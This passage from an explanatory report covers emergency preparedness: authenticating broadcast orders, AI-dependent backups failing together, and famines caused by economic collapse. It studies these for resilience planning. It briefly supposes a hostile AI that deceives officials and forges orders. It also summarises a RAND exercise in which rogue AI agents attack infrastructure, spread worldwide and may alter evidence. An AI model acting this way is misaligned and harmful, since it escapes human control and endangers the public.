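The case for such a network is strong because the other preparations depend on it. Denkenberger and colleagues expect their published research to help less in a worldwide blackout than in a nuclear winter, since the internet might disappear before anyone could share the plans. In a blackout caused by a pandemic, they would use the radios to find out whether the failure was local, regional or global before asking people to leave the cities.

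RECUR is better suited to a loss of communications than to false messages. Anyone with a powerful transmitter could broadcast on the same frequency, and people with receive-only radios cannot ask a suspicious sender for proof.

### When the message may be false

AI software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that impersonated senior US officials. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that, according to a State Department cable, someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsophisticated and had failed. But the targets had working phones and staff who could check with the State Department. A mayor who received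 a similar call during a blackout might have no way to verify it.

Attackers can send false official alerts without AI. In November 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission warned that intruders had taken over equipment linking radio studios to their transmitters and broadcast fake emergency tones. Listeners could not easily tell these from a real alert because they came from a familiar station.

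Cloned voices are harder to detect over shortwave because static hides small flaws. A satellite call may be encrypted, but that doesn't help if an attacker controls the caller's device or the satellite company's systems. On a mesh network, anyone who learns the group's password can join the conversation.

Pre-shared codes are the simplest defence against impersonation. Two offices keep identical paper lists of random codes and cross each one off after use. With six-digit codes, a forger has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the next one, even with a perfect copy of the governor's voice.

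Secret codes work well between a few offices but badly for a broadcast to thousands. Suppose all 4,000 RECUR sites held the same list, and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping it secret. The chance that every site succeeded would be:

0.999^4,000 ≈ 2%

A code read out over the air also doesn't prove that the rest of the message is genuine. An attacker who blocked a broadcast in one region could broadcast a different order there with the same code.

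Digital signatures avoid both problems, because the receivers don't have to keep anything secret:

1. Before any crisis, the government creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private key on a computer that never goes online, and gives every site the public key, on paper as well as on the laptop.
2. To send an order, an official uses the private key to calculate a signature from the exact text.
3. The laptop at each site uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Changing a single letter makes the check fail.
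4. Every order includes a date and serial number, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, which adds less than half a second to a shortwave message sent at 1,200 bits per second. The laptop that checks signatures has to stay offline, because malicious software could make it show a forged order as genuine. The private key also needs protection from theft. Officials need protection from deception, because if a hostile AI persuades a minister that a dam is about to burst, the evacuation order will carry a valid signature.

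Printed instructions avoid some of this. If a town has had the same booklet in its library for five years, an AI can't alter it over a network. The booklet can explain how to treat water and make tools, and list the orders that nobody should follow without extra proof. But it can't cover anything its writers didn't expect, and forgers could exploit those gaps by sending out fake corrections.

Known local messengers are good protection against cloned voices. A nurse or fire officer whom people have met many times can explain an order and answer questions about it. But an honest messenger can still deliver a forged written order, so the town hall should check the signature before sending her out. Large cities would need many messengers, and a newcomer or someone who speaks a minority language may not know any of them.

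Messages that could do more harm if fake should face stricter checks. If every message faced the strictest checks, people might ignore real warnings. Fake advice to store water would do little harm, so people can act on such advice immediately. A false order to abandon a city, hand over grain or shut down a power station could kill people, so any such order should need both a valid signature and confirmation through a second route, such as a courier. A hostile AI could still cause delay by flooding the radio with fake messages, even if nobody believed them.

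### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has tested how officials might respond to an attack by an AI system that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In total, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts took part. They played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

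In the opening scene, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

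The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI were responsible, rapid cooperation with China would be needed to lock down networks. Preparing to fight China would make that cooperation very difficult, so wrongly blaming China could be disastrous.

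Identifying the cause of a failure quickly would be hard. At Rogers, engineers needed about 14 hours to trace a fault their own colleagues had caused. Just over an hour after the network failed, the company's technology chief was warning competitors about possible cyberattacks. In the RAND scenario, investigators would have to examine systems in many countries while an AI might be altering the evidence. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

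Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted to coordinate with companies and other governments on a large scale. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecoms network, making ordinary calls and messages unreliable. They asked for a secure backup system that would be ready to use immediately. The fact that so few raised the problem suggests that experienced people easily assume their phones will work. Players in all four runs also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance. It would need its own authentication so that each government could be sure the other's messages did not come from the AI.

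Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying robots and other connected machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the crisis worse. Forgery would add to that danger, because if a government had asked people to smash certain machines, an AI could send out a longer, fake list that included hospital equipment and water pumps.

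The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what would work. Two-thirds of the players were analysts. The players were simply told that the AI had spread everywhere, and they sat in a meeting with a facilitator and briefings they could trust. None of them had to send an order over a damaged network or convince the recipient that it was genuine.

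## When AI runs the backup systems

A backup generator or ration plan is useful only if it works when other systems have failed. That is less certain when the backup depends on AI. An AI failure could then disable both the normal supply and its backup, even if nobody attacked either.

Emergency plans can still include AI. It could help crews find faults and help officials share out food, and in many emergencies it would probably save lives. The risk grows when several backups rely on the same AI, or when people can no longer run them without it.

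### What AI does now and what people propose

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists energy grids, water distribution, food systems, transport and supply chains among the sectors where organisations already use AI. The report, an expert assessment from Germany's computer science society, names sectors rather than particular installations, so it doesn't show how often AI makes the decisions and how often it only advises. A grid operator can fall back on a slower method if an AI that only advises stops working, but equipment that AI controls directly may stop too.

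The table separates current uses and trials from proposals.

| Area | In use or under test | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch (choosing which power stations run) | AI tools on some grids; demonstrations of faster grid calculations | AI that makes the choice itself |
| Microgrids | Controllers with fixed rules | AI that predicts demand and sunshine and manages the batteries |
| Food logistics | AI in supply chains and factories | AI that allocates food in a famine |
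| Indoor farming | Automatic controls; trials of AI control | AI-run farms that supply a region during a disaster |
| Crop forecasting | AI advice for large, mechanised farms | Forecasts for new crops in a changed climate |
| Emergency management | AI for forecasting and monitoring disasters | AI that takes over tasks when officials can't cope |

Indoor farming shows how a backup can bring new weaknesses. *AI-Driven Controlled Environment Agriculture as Resilient Infrastructure for U.S. Fresh-Produce Supply Chains* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) proposes AI-run greenhouses and indoor farms as a source of fresh food when droughts, floods or border closures interrupt normal supplies. Weather affects these farms less, but they need electricity, sensors, cloud services and software from outside companies. In a 2019 trial, AI controlled five greenhouse compartments of cherry tomatoes while Dutch commercial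 growers ran another for comparison. The trial shows that AI can manage a greenhouse in normal conditions, but it provides little evidence of how AI would perform in a disaster.

Indoor farming is also a fragile business. According to Vakhnovskyi, at least ten indoor-farming companies have gone bankrupt, restructured or closed since 2022. He works for a company himself and presents a framework rather than results. These farms mainly grow foods that provide few calories, such as lettuce, tomatoes and herbs, so in a famine their failure would matter much less than a failure in grain transport.

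Some companies already let AI act without waiting for approval. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, cites a survey of companies that use AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them. The survey covered companies in general, so utilities and food suppliers may be more cautious.

### Why three backups can fail together

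Suppose a hospital has three backup power supplies: a diesel generator, a large battery and a connection to a microgrid. Each fails 1 time in 100 when the hospital needs it. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all three fail together is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

Now suppose the same AI controller manages all three, and 10% of each supply's failures come from a fault in the controller that disables all of them. The shared fault occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, and each supply fails for its own reasons 0.009 of the time. The chance of losing all three becomes:

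0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

This is a common-mode failure, like the one at Rogers. Each supply is as reliable as before, but the hospital is about a thousand times more likely to lose all of them. Buying more backups barely helps:

| Number of backups | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
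| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Reducing the shared part from 10% to 1% would help much more than adding a fourth backup. The chance of losing all three backups would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

The danger is greater if the main grid relies on the same AI. Suppose the grid also fails 1 time in 100, and the shared fault again causes a tenth of those failures. Then whenever the grid fails, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three of the hospital's backups are down too.

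The 10% is only an illustration. The real figure would be hard to measure for AI-run backups, because complete failures are rare and the software keeps changing. The calculation also assumes that failures are accidental, but an attacker who finds the shared fault can wait to exploit it until just after bringing down the grid.

Backups that look separate can share a cause in several ways:

- One model: products with different brand names may run on the same AI model, and all of them stop if its developer withdraws it.
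- One cloud provider: different models may run in the same data centres.
- One update: a supplier may send the same faulty file to every customer at once.
- One training flaw: models from rival companies may make the same mistake because their developers used similar data.
- One attacker: someone who breaks into a supplier may reach all the sites it serves. Vakhnovskyi notes that a 2021 ransomware attack on a single meat company, JBS, shut 13 American plants.

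A training flaw may be the hardest of these to notice before a nuclear winter. Modern harvest records contain no nuclear winter, so two crop forecasting models trained on them could agree and both be badly wrong. A long blackout would cause a similar problem, because people would grow much of the food by hand. Schön and colleagues cite concerns that AI trained on data from large industrial farms would give small farms poor advice. They also interviewed a waste-sorting engineer whose team trained a model at one plant and found that it didn't work at another plant nearby.

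### One faulty update

CrowdStrike is a company whose security software watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers a faulty update. Crouse (2024), in *CrowdStrike*, reported that it affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. In February, the company added a feature that expected 21 pieces of information. The software on customers' computers supplied only 20.
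2. Tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position, as did the first few updates that used the feature.
3. The July update required a specific value in that position. A checking program approved it because the program also assumed that there would be 21.
4. Customers' computers tried to read the missing value and crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

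The outage hit services that people rely on when other services fail. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* lists hospitals, banks, public transport in several American cities, and 911 emergency services in Alaska, Indiana and New Hampshire. The outage also took broadcasters off the air, including Sky News in Britain. These organisations had no reason to think they shared a weak point.

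The file that caused the CrowdStrike outage was separate from the AI models in the company's software, so the outage is evidence about shared software in general. A similar fault in an AI model could be harder to repair. CrowdStrike's engineers traced the crash to code that supplied 20 inputs where 21 were expected, but a flaw that a model picked up in training may have no single line of code to correct.

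### One war

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage from data centres around the world. It divides each region into several zones, each with its own buildings, power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others should keep the region running.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the strikes, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The UAE region lost two of its three availability zones. Several large banks, two payment companies and the delivery platform Careem reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

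Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that water from fire suppression had caused further damage in some cases.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*. The company said the damage went beyond what it had designed its services to withstand. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, described the loss of customer data as permanent.

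Separate power and cooling had protected customers against accidents at single sites, but a war could damage every building within range. After the first strike, most customers in Bahrain moved their work to other regions, and AWS helped others restart from backups if they had them. Customers whose only copy of their data was in a lost zone could not recover it. A city that kept its ration register or microgrid software only in Bahrain would have been in the same position. It would also lose access to them, at least for a time, if a government switched off data centres to stop a rogue AI.

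### How errors spread and skills fade

Backups can also fail one after another when a mistake in one system causes mistakes in the next. Schön and colleagues describe how the output of a flawed AI model can become the input of other models. For example, a forecast might predict too large a harvest in one district. Transport planning software then sends the district's reserve grain elsewhere, and a third system sets the district's rations too high. The district runs out of food even though each program processes its inputs as its designers intended.

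People could stop this if they had time to check the forecast, but they may not. Jackson's explanation draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. AI agents can act faster than people can follow, and companies want to add them to systems that already have both problems. Jackson therefore expects AI accidents to become normal, but he expects even costly ones to fall well short of a national catastrophe.

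The loss of manual skills makes recovery harder after any of these failures. A food-security expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues feared that farmers would unlearn traditional techniques, stop growing indigenous crops and become dependent on AI. Control-room staff could lose their manual skills too. If a tenth of them leave each year and their replacements learn only the AI system, about a third of the staff will know the manual method after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and even they may not have used it in that time.

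The assessment explains how such failures could happen better than it shows how likely they are. It reviews other literature and adds six interviews, only two of them about farming and biodiversity. It presents the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the problems are. The fear about farming skills is plausible, but it is one expert's view and the loss has not been measured. Some skills needed in a long blackout, such as ploughing with oxen, disappeared from rich countries long before AI.

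### What AI could add

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI could make disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate, and suggests that it could support governments when officials have more work than they can handle. Both would be valuable in a nuclear winter, when a government would have to plan rations, new crops and fuel deliveries at once.

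Finding faults is a promising use of AI. At Rogers, a tool that compared recent changes with the first errors might have found the deleted filter sooner than the engineers did. AI can also find security flaws before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues write that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They warn that attackers can use the same abilities, so the overall effect on security is uncertain.

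Some decisions on a power grid are too fast for people, such as disconnecting customers when a town cut off from the main grid has too little generation. But simple automatic switches can do that without AI. AI is more useful for decisions that take minutes or hours, such as which districts to reconnect first after a black start or when to recharge a microgrid's batteries.

Better food planning could matter even more. In the calorie budget for the coldest year of a nuclear winter, a tenth of the food was wasted and people fell about 100 kcal a day short of their minimum. If better planning halved the waste, it would just close the gap. Nobody has shown that AI could do this in a famine. Much of the work is ordinary arithmetic, which conventional software can do on a laptop using rules that people can read. AI would be more useful for turning satellite images and inconsistent stock reports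 into the numbers that such software needs.

Refusing to use AI could lead to more deaths. Suppose an AI planner gets 95% of the necessary food to people when it works, while officials working by hand manage 85%, but the AI fails completely in 1 of every 50 emergencies. The AI still delivers about 93% on average. When it fails, however, a country without a manual plan delivers nothing. Keeping a manual plan raises the average only to about 95%, but it raises the worst result from zero to 85%. It therefore makes sense to use the AI and keep the manual plan.

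In a related argument, Jackson says a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could gain more in the long run than a rival that adopts it first, because accidents offset part of the benefit.

### Keeping backups usable without AI

The first rule is that people must be able to run essential equipment by hand. Operators ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine by switching equipment manually. Bengio and colleagues include human involvement among the measures that could keep critical functions going when AI fails. Having a person only approve an AI system's suggestions isn't enough, because that person may not know what to do when the suggestions stop.

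Manual operation is expensive because it needs people at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Staff also have to be able to reach the site. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

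Using different suppliers reduces the chance that one fault disables everything. The CrowdStrike update is reasonable evidence for this, since it did not crash computers that used other security software. But two products from different brands may use the same AI model or the same data centres, so buyers have to check what each one relies on. They also have to pay for two contracts, train staff on two systems and fix security flaws in both. If money is short, a simple controller with fixed rules may be a better second system than another AI.

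Even a single supplier can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike now does so, and it lets customers decide when to install this kind of update, but security fixes then arrive later at some sites. Because attackers now exploit new flaws so quickly, a utility has time to test an urgent fix on a few machines for a day or two, but not for a month.

Offline copies protect data and software when a network or data centre is lost. The strikes in the Gulf are the clearest evidence that copies elsewhere work, because customers who had them could restart in other regions. Copies in another part of the same cloud may not be enough if an attacker has stolen the customer's passwords or a blackout cuts off the network. A disconnected copy would survive both, but it goes out of date. A city that copies its ration register once a week could lose up to a week of changes. Opening the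 copy requires a working computer, so generator settings, the addresses of grain stores and the list of people who need medical care should also be on paper.

Drills show whether any of this works. Staff could switch off the AI, first in a simulation and later for a few hours in one real district, and time how long they take to restore power or send out food lorries. Drills take up working time, and a mistake in a real district could cause a small outage. But without them, a backup may be useless when people need it, as Spanish ambulance crews found with their older radios in 2025. According to Vakhnovskyi, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require annual crisis exercises for food and farming, but these would test dependence on AI only if the organisers turned it off.

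Bengio and colleagues find little research on how well resilience measures work against AI failures, and most of their examples come from other kinds of disaster. Regular drills could supply some of the missing evidence. If a control room takes two hours to reconnect a district by hand one year and five hours the next, its managers will know the skill is disappearing while they can still retrain people.

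## An AI-driven economic collapse with the harvest intact

AI could cause hunger even if sunlight, farmland and power stations were unharmed. People who lose their wages or savings, or whose currency loses its value, may be unable to buy the food that farmers are still growing. Most nuclear-winter preparations are ways to produce more food, which would do little for people who can't afford it. Grain reserves and ration plans could help, but cash payments and paid public work deal with the lack of income directly.

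### Hunger without a food shortage

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known account of such famines in his 1981 book *Poverty and Famines*. His 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements* starts from how people get their food. A farmer can eat what she grows, but a labourer has to exchange work for a wage and then the wage for food, and either exchange can fail.

Sen uses the word "entitlement" for all the combinations of goods that a person can legally obtain. It depends on what the person owns, such as land, savings or the ability to work, and on what other people will give in exchange. Someone starves when none of the combinations within reach includes enough food. For a family that lives on wages, the idea comes down to a simple formula:

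food within reach = (wages + savings + aid − unavoidable bills) / price of food

Mass unemployment reduces the wages, a bank failure wipes out the savings, and a currency collapse raises the price.

Famines can happen while an economy is growing. In Bengal in 1943, war spending raised incomes in Calcutta, and many rural labourers could no longer compete for food. Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, puts the deaths at two to three million. Sen says food per head had not fallen significantly. Other economists dispute his supply figures and argue that Bengal was short of food. His general argument doesn't depend on Bengal, because he accepts that a poor harvest is often one cause of a famine.

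Other famines happen in a slump. When drought ruined farmers in Ethiopia's Wollo province in 1973, food prices rose only moderately, because the hungry had no money to bid them up. A government that watched only harvests and food prices could therefore miss a famine caused by mass unemployment. Sen recommends watching jobs and wages as well.

An AI boom could hurt people the way Bengal's war boom did if it raised some people's incomes much more than others'. The effect on food would probably be weaker, since rich people can eat only so much grain, but they could still bid up the prices of meat, land and energy.

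### Mass loss of jobs

No country has lost jobs to AI on a scale that could cause widespread hunger. The clearest sign of any effect on jobs is among young Americans starting office careers.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age group and by how exposed occupations are to AI. In the August 2026 update, reported in The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026), employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew 10% in the rest, leaving the exposed group 19% behind (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Among workers of all ages, there was little or no difference between the two groups of occupations.

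The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), the gap narrows when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

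In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who want a job but are not officially unemployed, but it still showed no significant increase. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

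Other American figures also suggest that companies are hiring less rather than dismissing many people:

- The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. That is a shortfall of about 4.5%. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it.
- Since late 2022, vacancies have fallen faster in information and professional services than elsewhere, while layoffs in industries exposed to AI have followed the wider market, according to Mint's *AI impact on employment* (2026).
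- The bank Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) also cites an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but one weak month is little evidence of AI's effect on employment. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes the loss to high interest rates and inflation, and unemployment was only 4%. Revised figures also lowered the job totals for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

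An economic collapse caused by AI job losses is so far a forecast. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI raised American unemployment by 0.1 percentage points in a year, according to CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026). At that pace, unemployment would take 160 years to go from 4% to 20%, roughly the level in Argentina's crisis of 2002. If the yearly effect doubled every year, it would take between seven and eight years. The article also cites a faster projection, by Boston Consulting Group, that AI could eliminate up to 15% of American jobs within five years. How many people then went hungry would depend on how many found other work and what support they received.

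Poorer countries could suffer even if their own companies used little AI. A country that earns dollars by running call centres for foreign firms would lose that income if the firms switched to AI. Its currency could then fall, making imported food more expensive even for people who kept their jobs.

### A financial crash

Financial crashes are common, but nobody has shown that AI would cause one large enough to make food unaffordable. Such a crash could come from automated trading or the end of the AI investment boom.

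Automated trading has already caused sudden falls in share prices. On 6 May 2010, American shares dropped by about 9%, mostly within minutes, as trading programs reacted to one another. They recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. AI could make such falls more likely if many funds relied on the same model and so sold at the same time. But a brief fall in share prices does not stop wages or food deliveries. Most people would feel it only if it bankrupted banks or frightened them into refusing loans.

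The investment boom is a more plausible cause because of its size and the money that companies have borrowed. Jackson notes that American investment in advanced AI has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could pass a trillion. He warns that if AI accidents cost the leading developer more than its products earned, the company might never repay its creditors. The outcomes he describes range from a corporate bankruptcy to a national economic catastrophe, but they are hypothetical and he doesn't estimate their likelihood.

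For now, the AI boom is creating jobs. American factories added 101,000 workers and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). In October, companies were building data centres at an annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double the rate a year earlier. That is less than half a percent of national income, so a halt to construction alone would not wreck the economy. But the figure excludes most of the cost of the data centres' chips, and a crash would also reduce the value of pensions and other savings.

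Earlier crashes did much more damage to the economy when banks got into trouble. American shares lost about half their value after the internet boom ended in 2000, and unemployment peaked at just over 6%. In the crisis of 2008, when major banks failed or needed rescuing, unemployment reached 10%. Neither crash caused famine in the United States, which had unemployment insurance and food aid for poor families.

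### When credit and payments stop

Food can stop moving even when farmers have it and people have money, because nearly every step between the field and the shop relies on credit. A farmer borrows to buy seed and fertiliser and repays after the harvest. An importer's bank promises to pay the exporter once the grain is on a ship. A wholesaler delivers to shops and collects the money weeks later.

If banks stop trusting one another, an exporter may reject an importer's bank guarantee and keep the grain in port. Wholesalers may demand cash that shops don't have. After a few weeks, people with money could find empty shelves even though silos were full. If farmers still could not borrow by planting time, the next harvest would shrink.

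Card payments could also fail for technical reasons, as they did during the Rogers outage in Canada. That problem is easier to fix, because the money still exists and people trust it. A long, worldwide failure of credit and payments has no modern precedent and is the most speculative of these routes, but smaller failures happen often enough that governments plan for them.

### What happened in 2008, 1998 and 2002

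These crises give a rough idea of what happens when food becomes too expensive or incomes collapse, although AI caused none of them. The figures are rounded, and the poverty figures use different definitions of poverty.

| | World food prices, 2007–08 | Indonesia, 1998 | Argentina, 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | World economy still growing at first | Fell 13% | Fell 11% in 2002 |
| Prices | Rice roughly tripled in under a year | Up nearly 80%; food more than doubled | Up about 40% in 2002; food rose more |
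| Poverty | Up by about 100 million people, in an early World Bank estimate | Roughly doubled, to about a third of people | Rose from 38% to 58% in cities |
| Main relief | Food aid, lower import taxes, sales from reserves | Subsidised rice and public works | Monthly payments for part-time work |

The 2008 rice crisis happened in a year with a record world harvest. India and Vietnam restricted exports, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy before prices rose further. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later attributed about 45% of the increase in rice prices to governments trying to protect their own markets. Prices began to fall in May 2008, after news that Japan might sell rice from its reserves. Japan shipped hardly any of it, so the prospect of extra supply seems to have calmed buyers. The UN's food agency first estimated that the price rise had pushed the number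 of hungry people towards a billion, but it later concluded that hunger had increased less than that.

Indonesia's currency fell from about 2,400 rupiah to the dollar in mid-1997 to around 16,000 at its weakest in 1998. Drought had also reduced the rice harvest slightly. Open unemployment rose by only about one percentage point, because few people could afford to be without work, but average wages lost about a third of their buying power. In Central Java, researchers found that young children mostly kept their weight, but their mothers became thinner. More of the children also became anaemic as families bought less nutritious food, so counting calories alone would have missed much of the harm.

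The Indonesian government sold poor families up to 20 kilograms of rice a month at well below the market price. The programme reached many people, but village leaders often divided the rice among everyone, so the poorest received less than planned. Low-paid public works reached fewer people but were better targeted at families whose income had just fallen, because people with better options didn't apply.

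Argentina is the closest match to an economic collapse with the harvest intact. It harvested roughly 70 million tonnes of grain and oilseeds a year, enough to meet its people's calorie needs about nine times over. In December 2001, the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week to stop a run on the banks. It then let the peso fall, and the currency lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar. By May 2002, more than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. Late that year, newspapers reported that children were dying of malnutrition in the northern province of Tucumán.

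The main response was a programme that paid unemployed heads of households with children 150 pesos a month for about 20 hours a week of community work or training. It began in the spring of 2002 and reached about two million people within a year. The World Bank economists Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion compared participants with similar applicants who had not yet joined. They found that the programme reduced extreme poverty, although many ineligible families received payments and some eligible families did not.

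### A family whose income halves

Suppose a family earns 1,000 a month and spends 400 of it on food. Its income then falls to 500, and food prices rise by 50%. The same diet now costs 600, so even if the family spent its whole income on food, it could buy only five-sixths of what it used to eat.

The family must also pay for rent, fuel and medicine. If it can cut those bills to 250 a month, it has 250 left for food. A basic diet of grain, beans, oil and a few vegetables cost 200 before the crisis and costs 300 now, so the family is 50 short each month. A richer family that spent a tenth of its income on food before the crisis would need 30% of its reduced income to keep the same diet.

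The table shows how different measures would change the poorer family's position.

| Measure | Money for food | Cost of basic diet | Left over or short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 300 | Short by 50 |
| Cash payment of 100 | 350 | 300 | 50 left over |
| Public job paying 150 | 400 | 300 | 100 left over |
| Half the basic diet at the old price | 250 | 250 | Just enough |
| Reserves limit the price rise to 25% | 250 | 250 | Just enough |
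| New food factory, ready in two years | 250 | 300 | Short by 50 until then |

Savings of 600 would cover the gap for a year, but if the bank failed, the family would be short from the first month.

Which measure works depends partly on how much food prices rise. If they doubled, the basic diet would cost 400, and the cash payment would leave the family 50 short. A ration of the whole basic diet at the old price would still cost the family 200. Cash payments therefore need to rise with food prices, or governments need to supplement them with food.

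### Which preparations still help

Grain reserves help if food prices have risen, and they could be much smaller than a reserve for nuclear winter because farmers would still be harvesting crops. In a country of 10 million people, feeding everyone for five years would take about 9.6 million tonnes of dry food. Giving the poorest fifth half of their calories for one year would take about 190,000 tonnes, one-fiftieth as much. Selling the grain on the open market would lower prices for everyone, but a family with no income would need it free.

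Suspending biofuel requirements could also lower grain prices quickly, but it would not replace lost wages.

Ration plans are useful because a ration card gives people a claim to food that does not depend on their wages. But plans that governments might write for nuclear winter would need changes. Rationing in a nuclear winter has to limit how much people eat because food is scarce. After an economic collapse, food may be plentiful, and strict limits or very low official prices could discourage farmers and traders from selling it. A cheap basic ration for people who need it, alongside an ordinary market, would suit those conditions better.

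Trade agreements would help protect importing countries from export bans like those of 2008. A country whose currency has collapsed would also need loans or foreign aid to pay for the grain. Open trade can also take food away from hungry people. Sen points out that food left Wollo and 1840s Ireland during their famines because buyers elsewhere could pay more. Argentine farmers also had a stronger reason to export after the peso fell. The government taxed those exports, which held down prices at home and raised money for relief.

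Offline payments would solve a narrower problem by letting people keep buying food if networks failed while they still trusted the money. Shops could accept banknotes, paper vouchers or cards that store a small balance on a chip and settle the transaction later. These methods would have done little for Argentines whose government had frozen their accounts. Many of them joined barter clubs that printed their own notes, but the clubs issued too many, forgers added more, and most of the clubs collapsed. A voucher scheme needs protection against forgery and a backer that will redeem the vouchers for food.

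New food factories help least because they would take between six months and several years to build, while the crises in Indonesia and Argentina did much of their damage within a year. The food might also be too expensive. At $250 a tonne, the wheat for a day's calories costs about 15 cents, compared with at least 43 cents for sugar made from wood. Ignoring the cost of milling and transporting the grain, wheat prices would have to roughly triple before the sugar could compete.

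### Cash, food or public jobs

Sen's reasoning helps governments choose between giving money and giving food. If people can't afford food, cash lets them buy it and gives traders a reason to bring it to them. But cash mostly raises prices if traders can't or won't respond because the food isn't there, payments have failed, or a few sellers control the market.

Cash has practical advantages when markets still work. Private traders often have lorries that a government would struggle to requisition. Families can stay at home instead of moving to relief camps, and their spending keeps local shops and transport in business. Sen also gives reasons to hand out food. It may be faster in an acute famine, it seems to improve nutrition more directly, and corrupt officials may find food harder to steal unnoticed.

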